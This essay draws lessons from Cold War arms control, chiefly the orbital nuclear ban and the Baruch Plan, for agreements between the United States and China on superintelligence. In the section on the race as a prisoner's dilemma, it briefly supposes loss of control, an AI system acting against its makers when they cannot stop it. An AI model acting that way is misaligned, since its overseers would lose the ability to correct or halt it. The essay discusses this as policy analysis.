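# Lessons from arms control for agreements on superintelligence: when rival powers accept rules before a technology is decisive

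## What does it mean to agree rules before a technology is decisive?

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. Much of it has dealt with weapons that both sides already had, but rivals have sometimes agreed rules for a weapon or a place before either of them dominated it. In 1967, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Outer Space Treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Such a rule is an early limit, agreed before the technology has given any party a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival can stop its holder from imposing its will.

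Some researchers and campaigners now want an early limit on superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Most critics of the idea doubt that it is feasible, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026): the United States and China might both be better off if both stopped, and each would still have a reason to carry on. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. Calls for a ban concern the narrower thing.)

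### What arms control is for

Most later writers use the definition of arms control from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes at length. Schelling and Halperin started from the idea that a country's military relation with a potential enemy is never pure conflict. In their view, both sides want to avoid a war neither seeks, to limit the violence if war comes, and to hold down the "costs and risks of the arms competition."

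These aims can conflict. A treaty might save a lot of money without making war less likely. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, points out that under arms control, unlike disarmament, states could even agree to build more of some weapon if that made a crisis less dangerous. The usual example of such a weapon is the missile submarine, which is very hard for an enemy to destroy in a first strike. Larsen adds that most analysts rank preventing war above the other two aims.

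Before about 1960, the common assumption was that political tension had to ease before rivals could agree on anything substantial. Schelling's generation thought the shared fear of nuclear war was a sufficient basis for agreement, even between governments that went on opposing each other everywhere else. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a study of what governments have wanted from such talks, shows that states also negotiate for advantage, by seeking stricter limits on the adversary than on themselves or by restricting whatever the adversary does best. Both points are relevant to the United States and China. A country that is behind will consider whether a proposal to freeze everyone in place is an attempt to gain an advantage over it.

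### Why superintelligence might be decisive, and why it might not

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out the case for expecting a decisive advantage. They begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Such a system could do AI research and help to design a better successor, which would be better still at designing the next one, and so on. This process is called an intelligence explosion. A country that entered it a few months early might come out very far ahead.

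The other step is turning that lead into power. Some analysts worry that a superintelligent system could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent, which is the main reason great powers cannot simply give each other orders.

Skeptics dispute both steps. On the first, they say that even brilliant designs still have to be procured and manufactured, and that spies may pass the leader's methods to the follower before the lead matters much. The political scientist James Fearon disputes the second in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that a disarming first strike has to work completely the first time, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can respond cheaply with decoys,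 random movement, command systems with no outside connection, and other ways of delivering a bomb. On this view, even a state with a huge economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon's argument seems strong against the idea of a bloodless disarming strike, but it is weaker against slower forms of coercion, which need no invasion. Rendall and colleagues answer that humans guessing at the limits of a superintelligence may be like gorillas guessing how humans could beat them. That may be true, but it is a reason to avoid confidence either way, not evidence that the deterrent would fail. For an agreement, beliefs may matter more than the truth here. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that governments act on what they expect a technology to do. A leader who wrongly believes that a rival is about to win will behave much like one who is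 right.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

The standard description of the competition is the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that dates from work at the research institute RAND in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The police hold two partners in crime, and each must decide whether to betray the other or keep silent. In the AI version, the prisoners are two governments, one ahead in the technology (the leader) and one trying to catch up (the follower). Each chooses to pause its most advanced AI development or to advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives each of the four possible results a letter and an illustrative number.

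| Result for one country | It | Its rival | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (T) | advances | pauses | 3.2 |
| Mutual restraint (C) | pauses | pauses | 2.5 |
| Mutual race (R) | advances | advances | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances (S) | pauses | advances | 0.6 |

Gan assumes that each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and that the two split control evenly when they make the same choice. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Mutual restraint (C) is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, a breakout (T) 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and a mutual race (R) 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that pauses while its rival advances (S) keeps only its survival, so it gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2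 = 0.6. Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, but the argument depends on the order of the payoffs, T > C > R > S.

Beijing does better by advancing whatever it expects Washington to do. If Washington pauses, Beijing can advance and have full control instead of sharing it. If Washington advances, Beijing can race and keep half instead of losing its say in what follows. Washington reasons the same way, so both advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0 when it could have had 2.5. Trust would not solve this, because a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by exploiting it.

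Not everyone accepts this order. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), treat it as central to the case for racing and argue that the case overstates what the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would pause if it could be sure the other would too. That might be so if loss of control (an AI system acting against its makers' intentions when they cannot stop it) were likely enough to push T below C.

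If the prisoner's dilemma is the right description, a promise to pause is worth little by itself, and an agreement has to make cheating not worth the risk. Defection is breaking an agreement, secretly or openly, while the other side keeps it. A breakout is a defection meant to win an important lead before the other side can respond, and T is the reward for a successful breakout. To prevent that success, the other side must discover the breakout while it can still respond. The response window is the time from the start of the secret advance until a response is no longer possible.

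Verification is how each party checks that the others comply. States can make some checks without permission, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. In AI, the natural thing to watch is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Other checks need on-site inspectors, and an inspection open enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. This problem is called the transparency–security trade-off. Donald Brennan, a strategist of Schelling's generation, sensibly suggested judging it by whether a control scheme removes more danger than it introduces.

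### The timing dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change its course easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Reaching agreement late is also harder for rival powers because the leader has to give up more than the follower. A government that signs early gives up only a possible advantage. Later, the leader gives up an advantage it can see and measure, while the follower gives up a contest it was losing. By then the leader no longer has to guess its value of T in the table.

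Agreeing rules early is also difficult because a treaty has to define what it limits. Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define superintelligence when, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. They are right, but a drafter who accepts the danger still has to specify what an inspector should count.

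Uncertainty about the technology may also help rivals agree. Roussel and colleagues model two states that choose between racing and pausing, and vary how sure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. When they raise this uncertainty, pausing becomes the rational choice over a wider range of conditions, because neither state can count on winning a race. When they lower it, the leader grows confident and the follower desperate. This favours acting early, while uncertainty is still high. But in the same model, racing is hardest to stop when the two states are nearly level, because a little corner-cutting may then decide the outcome. Rivals are often nearly level at the start, so there may be no easy time to agree.

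Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, doubts that uncertainty is useful at all. In the volume that carries Fearon's chapter, she argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the real danger, because states will misjudge what their rivals have and intend, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. The two positions depend on different kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether anyone can win should make a government cautious, but uncertainty about how close the other side already is could easily make it rash. In practice, a government is likely to face both.

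### Where the race stands in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI, but estimates of the gap differ. In December, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reported the latest figures from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models. On 3 December 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on a fixed index of benchmarks, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. An earlier Claude model had reached 337 about 93 days before, so the gap was about three months. A week before these figures, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) had put it at up to nine months.

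Government testers also disagree about the trend. In May the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the US and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap and that the agency probably has a political agenda. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that by July the UK's AI Security Institute had found the gap was narrowing, with Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. A fair summary is that Chinese models trail by three to nine months. These figures all compare released models, so they exclude any models that laboratories in either country are holding back.

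How China keeps up is also in dispute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of November, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But when the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July, the AI researcher Michiel Bakker judged that such copying alone could not explain its results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. This matters for any pause because a follower that learns mainly from the leader will slow down when the leader stops.

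Some scholars deny that China is racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, calls the story of a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues find little evidence of racing in China's public statements or conduct, and none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

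The main evidence on the other side is a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, that Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu announced in 2025. It shows one Chinese company's aims, not necessarily the state's. The House committee does see a deliberate state-backed strategy in China's practice of giving away its models' weights, the files that let anyone run a model, but it describes the aim as making the world dependent on Chinese AI. A government could pursue that aim without having any plan for superintelligence.

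On present evidence the sceptics have the stronger case, at least about Beijing's intentions so far. Rendall and colleagues warn that those intentions could change if China's leaders come to believe the American story. Their present attitude doesn't make an agreement easy either. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, thinks Beijing allows the release of such strong models mostly because it sees no existential danger in AI. If he is right, China's leaders have little reason either to race to superintelligence or to sign a treaty against it.

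## How did the United States and the Soviet Union ban nuclear weapons from orbit?

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1960 that no country should put nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1963 not to do so, and put that promise into a treaty in 1967. Inspection was the main obstacle for the first three years, until the two countries agreed to do without it.

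### The Antarctic model

Eisenhower had a recent precedent in the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed in December 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful use and bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions there. Seven of the signatories had claimed territory in Antarctica, and the treaty neither recognises nor cancels their claims. It also lets the parties send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors at home but could accept them in Antarctica, where it had little to hide.

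In September 1960 Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to extend the Antarctic Treaty's approach to space. He proposed that no country own the Moon or the planets, or put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The orbital ban was conditional on "appropriate verification" through the United Nations (Porteous 2025, *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*). This was a much bigger demand than inspection in Antarctica, because inspectors at a launch site would see the rockets on which a country's nuclear missiles are based, rather than huts and weather instruments.

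John Kennedy's administration kept the condition at first. In April 1962 it included an orbital ban in its draft treaty on general and complete disarmament, with inspection of space vehicles and advance notice of every launch. Hardly anyone expected that treaty to succeed, because it aimed to abolish most of the world's weapons in stages. According to *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, Canada's foreign minister surprised the American negotiators in Geneva that spring by proposing a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. The administration then had to decide whether it wanted a separate ban.

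### Kennedy, the committee and the Joint Chiefs

Spy satellites made a ban difficult. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from orbit since 1960, and Soviet diplomats wanted a rule against it. On 26 May 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum 156* (1962), Kennedy told the State Department to form a committee and find a negotiating position that protected the satellites without abandoning disarmament. The committee included the Defense Department, the CIA, the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, whose existence the government kept secret until 1992.

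Published accounts disagree about the order of events in the summer of 1962, but State Department records settle most of it. Porteous writes that Kennedy set up the Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy in March, amid Soviet propaganda about an American nuclear test called Starfish Prime, but that test took place in July. The committee's *Report on Political and Informational Aspects of Satellite Reconnaissance Policy* went to Kennedy with a covering note dated 2 July, about a week before the test, and the National Security Council discussed it on 10 July, just after the test. The test therefore cannot be why the committee was set up, though it must have influenced what followed.

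Late on 8 July, Hawaiian time, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, street lamps went out and telephones failed. The lasting damage was in orbit, where the Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion and satellites kept flying through them. Porteous counts eight satellites damaged or destroyed, out of 24 in orbit. Buono names six, including a Soviet satellite, Britain's first satellite, and the American communications satellite Telstar. Within a month, Kennedy asked officials which remaining tests they could drop, partly because he was concerned about an astronaut who was about to fly.

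The committee's view of a separate ban is also in dispute. Porteous says that it opposed one unanimously and that Kennedy overruled it. Buono also says that it recommended "firm opposition", because the proposal lacked inspection, but mentions internal disagreements. The July report itself states that the members were "not agreed" on whether to propose a ban, and the National Security Council sent that question back to them. These accounts may describe different stages of the argument. They all fit the most important fact, that Kennedy himself raised the option of a ban without inspectors. In a memo that July, he asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects" and what it could detect with its own systems.

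The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the ban most clearly, arguing that it would hamper American military space programmes and set a bad precedent for agreements without inspection. They also expressed an early form of the fear of breakout, that the ban would give Moscow a "free period" to develop an orbital weapon in secret, with no risk of the United States overtaking it. Kaysen's 2 October memo to the Secretary of State (1962) records that Kennedy read their comments and approved the ban anyway.

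The Soviet Union then turned it down. On 17 October, in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin told an American official that any such ban would also require the United States to remove its bases in Europe and Asia. The crisis seems to have made both sides more willing to negotiate, and both leaders wrote afterwards that they wanted progress on arms control. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, the envoy he was sending to Moscow for talks on a nuclear test ban, to explore an agreement on weapons in orbit too, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The test ban that followed in August outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but did not prohibit placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

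Raymond Garthoff, the State Department official who had served as the committee's executive secretary, seems to have cleared the last obstacle, which was Soviet concern about inspection. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told him privately that Moscow had been "very wary" of possible inspection. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on it. On 19 September Gromyko told the General Assembly that his government was ready to agree. Porteous, who tells the story, gives Garthoff a good deal of credit for this. That may be generous, since Harriman had already raised the subject and Kennedy had been willing for almost a year.

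On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on all states not to station weapons of mass destruction in space. The resolution endorsed matching promises by the United States and the Soviet Union but was not legally binding. Gallagher and Steinbruner, in *Origins of the Rules for Space*, attribute the choice of promises over a treaty to American domestic politics (a treaty would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate). The promise became law in Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, whose parties agreed not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way.

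### Why inspection went, and what the United States could see

Washington had spent years demanding inspection and blaming Moscow for refusing it, but in this case it did not want inspection either. An inspector who could look inside Soviet satellites before launch could also look inside American ones and find their reconnaissance cameras. The Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy said that, outside a few specific disarmament agreements, the United States could not accept pre-launch inspection or any duty to declare what every satellite was for. The position had hardened by 1966, when American negotiators had orders to abandon the treaty talks if access to satellites became a requirement, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, which draws on files in Lyndon Johnson's presidential library.

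Soviet leaders had their own secrets to protect, and they regarded inspection as espionage. In the test-ban talks, they worried that it would reveal how much weaker their arsenal was than the American one. They had also objected to American spy satellites, but they largely dropped that objection in 1963, when their own were becoming useful. Given the transparency–security trade-off, both sides preferred being watched from a distance to admitting inspectors.

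Monitoring satellites from a distance had serious limits. In a February 1967 memo quoted by The Space Review, the Pentagon said it was very confident it could detect a satellite at launch and could easily find one in low orbit. But it could not reliably tell what was inside, and a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. In 1966, the Joint Chiefs had accepted the treaty but warned that the United States could not verify whether a satellite carried a weapon of mass destruction.

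Plans to close this gap achieved little. The Air Force designed Program 922 to fly close to suspicious satellites, perhaps with detectors for nuclear material, but the government cut its funding during the Vietnam War and it never flew a mission. Another American system could attack satellites with nuclear-armed missiles, but it needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch. NASA considered whether its astronauts could inspect satellites and pointed out that the satellites might be booby-trapped.

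The Johnson administration nevertheless told the Senate that it could verify the treaty well enough. Officials argued in a memo of December 1966 that a single bomb in orbit would not alter the strategic balance. To gain an advantage, the Soviet Union would need many weapons, with launches and ground support to match, and it could hardly hide all that. The United States therefore only had to notice a militarily important violation early enough to respond before the Soviet Union gained anything from it. One of Kennedy's advisers had earlier estimated that there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit.

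This argument holds only if one or two hidden weapons would add little to the threat. That was true of bombs aimed at cities, because each side already had hundreds of missiles that could hit the same targets, but it was already doubtful for bombs aimed at satellites, as Starfish Prime had shown.

### Racing to a Moon that nobody could own

The treaty opened for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before Apollo 11, while both powers were still trying to land people on the Moon. Article II nonetheless bars every nation from claiming the Moon or any other part of outer space, whether by declaring sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. Both powers had already accepted this principle in December 1961, when the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution that the United States had drafted. The Assembly repeated the principle two years later in a declaration of legal principles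 for space.

Gallagher and Steinbruner argue that the United States agreed in advance to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit mainly because of its satellites. Johnson wanted every country to be free to use space without asking permission, and as a senator had said that the United States recognised no "landlords of outer space". If nations could own parts of space, they might charge for passage or refuse it. To get the freedom to use space written down, the United States accepted a Brazilian proposal that exploration should benefit all countries, whatever their level of development.

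Article II's ban on claiming the Moon probably also protected each government in case it lost the race there. Until late in the 1960s neither could be sure of landing first, and each would have lost more from a rival's claim than it could expect to gain from its own, which would have been nearly impossible to enforce. The ban did not slow either country down, because the winner would still get the prestige, which was most of what they were competing for.

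The Outer Space Treaty only partly followed the Antarctic model of inspection. The American delegation wanted every installation on the Moon to be open to all parties, as stations in Antarctica are. The Soviet delegation objected that unannounced visits could be dangerous and insisted that visits be reciprocal and arranged in advance. The United States accepted these conditions because it believed that anyone using them to avoid an inspection would be easy to spot. The resulting right of inspection, in Article XII, covers bases on the Moon, though none existed at the time, but does not cover satellites in orbit, which might carry weapons.

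The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further. It declared the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and called for an international regime to govern mining once it became feasible. The regime was to give special consideration to poorer countries and to those whose efforts had made the mining possible. The United States, the Soviet Union and China did not join. The agreement might have taken part of a spacefaring power's profits, whereas Article II of the Outer Space Treaty had only ruled out claims that such a power could barely have enforced.

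The United States and the Soviet Union both stayed out of the 1979 Moon Agreement, and what the agreement required them to give up seems to explain this better than its timing. The United States had already won the race to the Moon by then, which might explain its refusal, but the Soviet Union had lost that race and also stayed out.

### Was the ban easy because orbital bombs were useless?

People have dismissed the ban since the 1960s because, they say, it outlawed a weapon nobody wanted. Much of the technical evidence supports them. A bomb released from a satellite stays in orbit until a rocket slows it down, and the satellite passes near a given target only at certain times. A missile in a silo is cheaper, more accurate and always ready. In 1958 Eisenhower's science advisers called satellite bombers "clumsy and ineffective". In 1962 the CIA judged that orbital weapons would compare poorly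 with land-based missiles until the end of the decade and that their near-term military effectiveness would be "minimal". Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said publicly that September that putting bombs in orbit was not a rational strategy for the foreseeable future.

Some military officers disagreed. According to Buono, the Air Force generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt pressed for research on orbital bombardment in 1958, but the deputy defence secretary forbade them even to put it in their plans. The Air Force later commissioned studies with titles such as *Strategic Orbital System*. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs thought that space-based weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines. Schelling accused opponents of orbital bombs of "intellectual laziness". He doubted that the bombs would replace missiles or submarines, but thought they might make a surprise attack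 less tempting, because the attacker would have one more kind of weapon to destroy.

Soviet conduct is the best evidence that there was interest in putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union began the first of three programmes for an orbital missile in March 1961 and was still running two of them when it backed Resolution 1884. The missile, called a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), enters a low orbit and brakes out of it before completing a circuit. It could therefore fly the long way round the Earth and approach the United States from the south, while American early-warning radars faced north. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that it would come from a direction the Americans did not expect.

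The objection is largely right, but while the weapon's low value explains why the ban required little sacrifice and why an agreement without inspectors was tolerable, it does not explain why either side bothered to agree. Each superpower built many weapons of doubtful value because it feared the other would, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that orbital bombs would start another such cycle, a "grim game" of weapons and counter-weapons. The ban helped to prevent that. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from keeping the one kind of orbital weapon that offered it a distinct military advantage. As a precedent, the case shows rivals giving up an option that both thought poor, though neither was sure, and that neither expected to decide the Cold War.

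### What the treaty left open

The treaty faced its first challenge in November 1967, a month after it took effect, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had been testing a fractional orbital bombardment system. He said the tests did not violate the treaty because they had carried no warhead, the vehicle had come down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not ban development. Some members of Congress were angry, and State Department officials complained internally that nothing in the treaty said a weapon had to complete a full orbit to violate it. The administration overruled the officials and later said that even a test with a live warhead would have been allowed.

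McNamara's first and third reasons were sound. The later position is hard to reconcile with Article IV, which bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit and sets no minimum number of orbits. The Space Review attributes the administration's leniency to its other needs, above all Soviet help in finishing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union never used the system to put a warhead in orbit and eventually abandoned it.

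The ban had larger gaps, since it did not cover conventional weapons in orbit or most weapons for attacking satellites. In 1968 the Soviet Union began testing an interceptor that moved into orbit near its target. It stopped the tests in 1971, during détente, and Washington took this as a sign of mutual restraint. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1976. President Jimmy Carter responded by developing a more advanced American anti-satellite weapon while offering to negotiate a ban on such weapons. Some officials saw the new weapon as a bargaining chip. Others doubted that the United States should restrain itself at all, now that Soviet forces relied on satellites too.

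Three rounds of talks in 1978 and 1979 produced no agreement, and the talks lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan's administration had little interest in reviving them and tested the American weapon against an old US satellite in 1985. *Keeping Outer Space Nuclear Weapons Free* (Kimball, 2024) explains that Washington stayed wary of binding limits partly because they might restrict missile defence. Russia and China have long proposed their own treaty against weapons in space, but it would not cover ground-based anti-satellite missiles. The Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists five years since 2017 in which Russia put probable prototypes of anti-satellite weapons into low orbit.

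In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would break the Outer Space Treaty. US officials have since described it as nuclear. Vladimir Putin replied that Russia opposed placing nuclear weapons in space. American officials linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in 2022, but did not call the satellite a weapon. By April 2025 it appeared to be tumbling out of control, according to The Jerusalem Post. A year later the head of US Space Command said only that the Russians were "thinking about" placing such a weapon in orbit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026).

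The warnings became much more specific in November 2026. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). German media, citing intelligence, then reported that Russia had already built one, called Sputnik-S, and fitted it with a warhead, and that it could launch within 60 days. NATO allies had heard that the launch could come in December, according to *Washington warned of a Russian nuclear satellite in 2024* (Zoria, 2026). Moscow called the reports unfounded. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, said in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026) that he saw no evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit.

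Russia has a plausible motive. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) says that Moscow is interested in anti-satellite weapons because it wants to keep its nuclear deterrent credible, and that Soviet planners already expected to destroy American satellites at the start of a nuclear war. This motive makes the German reports believable but does not confirm them. As McNamara read the treaty, Russia would break it only by putting the weapon in orbit, no matter how long it had spent building it.

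If the launch happens, other countries will be in much the same position as the Pentagon in 1967. They will see the rocket go up but will not easily prove what it carries. Porteous argues that modern sensors and satellites that can approach one another have removed the technical obstacles to inspection in orbit. This seems too confident, because radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so an inspecting satellite would have to come very close to detect it.

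In 1967 the treaty's makers could safely leave out inspection because it took hundreds of weapons to matter. Now even one bomb could also matter. More than 13,000 satellites work in low orbit, and most have little protection against radiation. Porteous cites a US defence study which found that a single small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable all the unprotected ones within weeks to months. The treaty therefore has to prevent even a single launch.

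### The treaty as a model for AI

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, is the best-known advocate of the treaty as a lesson for AI. Harding (2020) argues in *Lessons from history* that the present tension between Washington and Beijing does not make agreement impossible, because the superpowers agreed on rules for a young and uncertain technology even when they seemed close to nuclear war. She also admires how little the treaty attempts. Negotiators settled what they could, and by the time people landed on the Moon there was a legal framework to build on. She stresses political leadership and gives Kennedy much of the credit.

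Kennedy got the orbital ban by limiting its scope. He separated it from general disarmament and later dropped the demand for inspection. A more ambitious proposal would probably have failed in Geneva like the others. Harding is right about Kennedy's importance, but the files show less idealistic motives than her account suggests. Protecting spy satellites mattered to his officials at least as much as the ideal of keeping space peaceful.

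She is less persuasive when she says that the treaty fails to account for private companies. Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. This may be one of the treaty's more useful clauses for AI, because private laboratories do most of the work in that field.

Harding's critics mostly object to the comparison itself. In a later book, *AI Needs You* (2024), she calls AI a blank sheet for global norms, much as space was in the mid-twentieth century. *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman's (2026) review of the book, calls this an exaggeration and suggests that the limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example. In a Quartz interview about Harding's essay, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation noted that rockets were rare in the 1960s, while businesses already use algorithms everywhere. Khan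 would add a permanent body that can revise the rules as the technology changes. The Outer Space Treaty has no such body, so an American defence secretary decided at a press conference what counted as an orbit.

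## When did early limits fail because one side was ahead?

The superpowers gave up little by keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, because neither had put any there. In three other cases, an early limit would have required the United States to give up a lead. American officials considered international control of the atomic bomb in 1946, a hydrogen bomb test ban between 1949 and 1952, and a ban on missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1970. None led to an agreement, and each time the Soviet Union caught up within about five years.

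### The Baruch Plan

When the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bombs would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. He turned to cooperation when he found they did not, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the episode's lessons for technologies such as AI. Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to chair a committee on safeguards, and the committee gave most of the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, taught the others the physics and led the drafting.

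Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues started with inspection but gave up on it as the main safeguard. They explained in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, that producing atomic power and producing bombs involve mostly the same work. Only a country's own promise would stop it from switching from one to the other. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the meters. They could easily miss a process they had never heard of, and the best scientists would not want such a dreary job.

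The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still do safe research and build power reactors. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a national plant was for, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority would be a violation. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would know at once and would have plants on their own soil to use. The design depended on the others having enough time to respond. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

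One part of the design was unsound. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, soon objected that this would not work reliably. Without denaturing, the line between safe and dangerous activities was much harder to draw.

President Harry Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan. He gave private industry a larger role in mining and added punishment for violations. The earlier report had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the plan. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan*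 (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no great power should be able to veto it in the UN Security Council.

Much of the argument that followed was about the veto, though it probably made little practical difference. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council did. But the United States and its allies had a majority in the UN, and Moscow saw the veto as its protection against them. Baruch had made the plan depend on removing the veto, which added little security and which the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse.

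### Who should go first?

The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once a system of control was working. One of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and discuss control afterwards. Each government would punish its own violators. He later called the American proposals unacceptable "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

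Either order of disarmament and inspection left one side exposed. If the United States had disarmed first and then found that the Soviet Union was cheating, it would have lost its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. If the Soviet Union had let in inspectors first, they would have learned where its mines and laboratories were, and the United States could still have left the agreement and kept its bombs. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two advantages in the negotiations, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted information on both before deciding whether to keep negotiating. Soviet fears of attack also had some basis, since several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

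Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey as one of Baruch's changes to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and call it a hidden American veto. This is a little unfair to Baruch, because the report had already put control of raw materials first and set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. It also reassured American readers that their country would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway. A more tactful negotiator than Baruch would have had the same difficulty with these terms.

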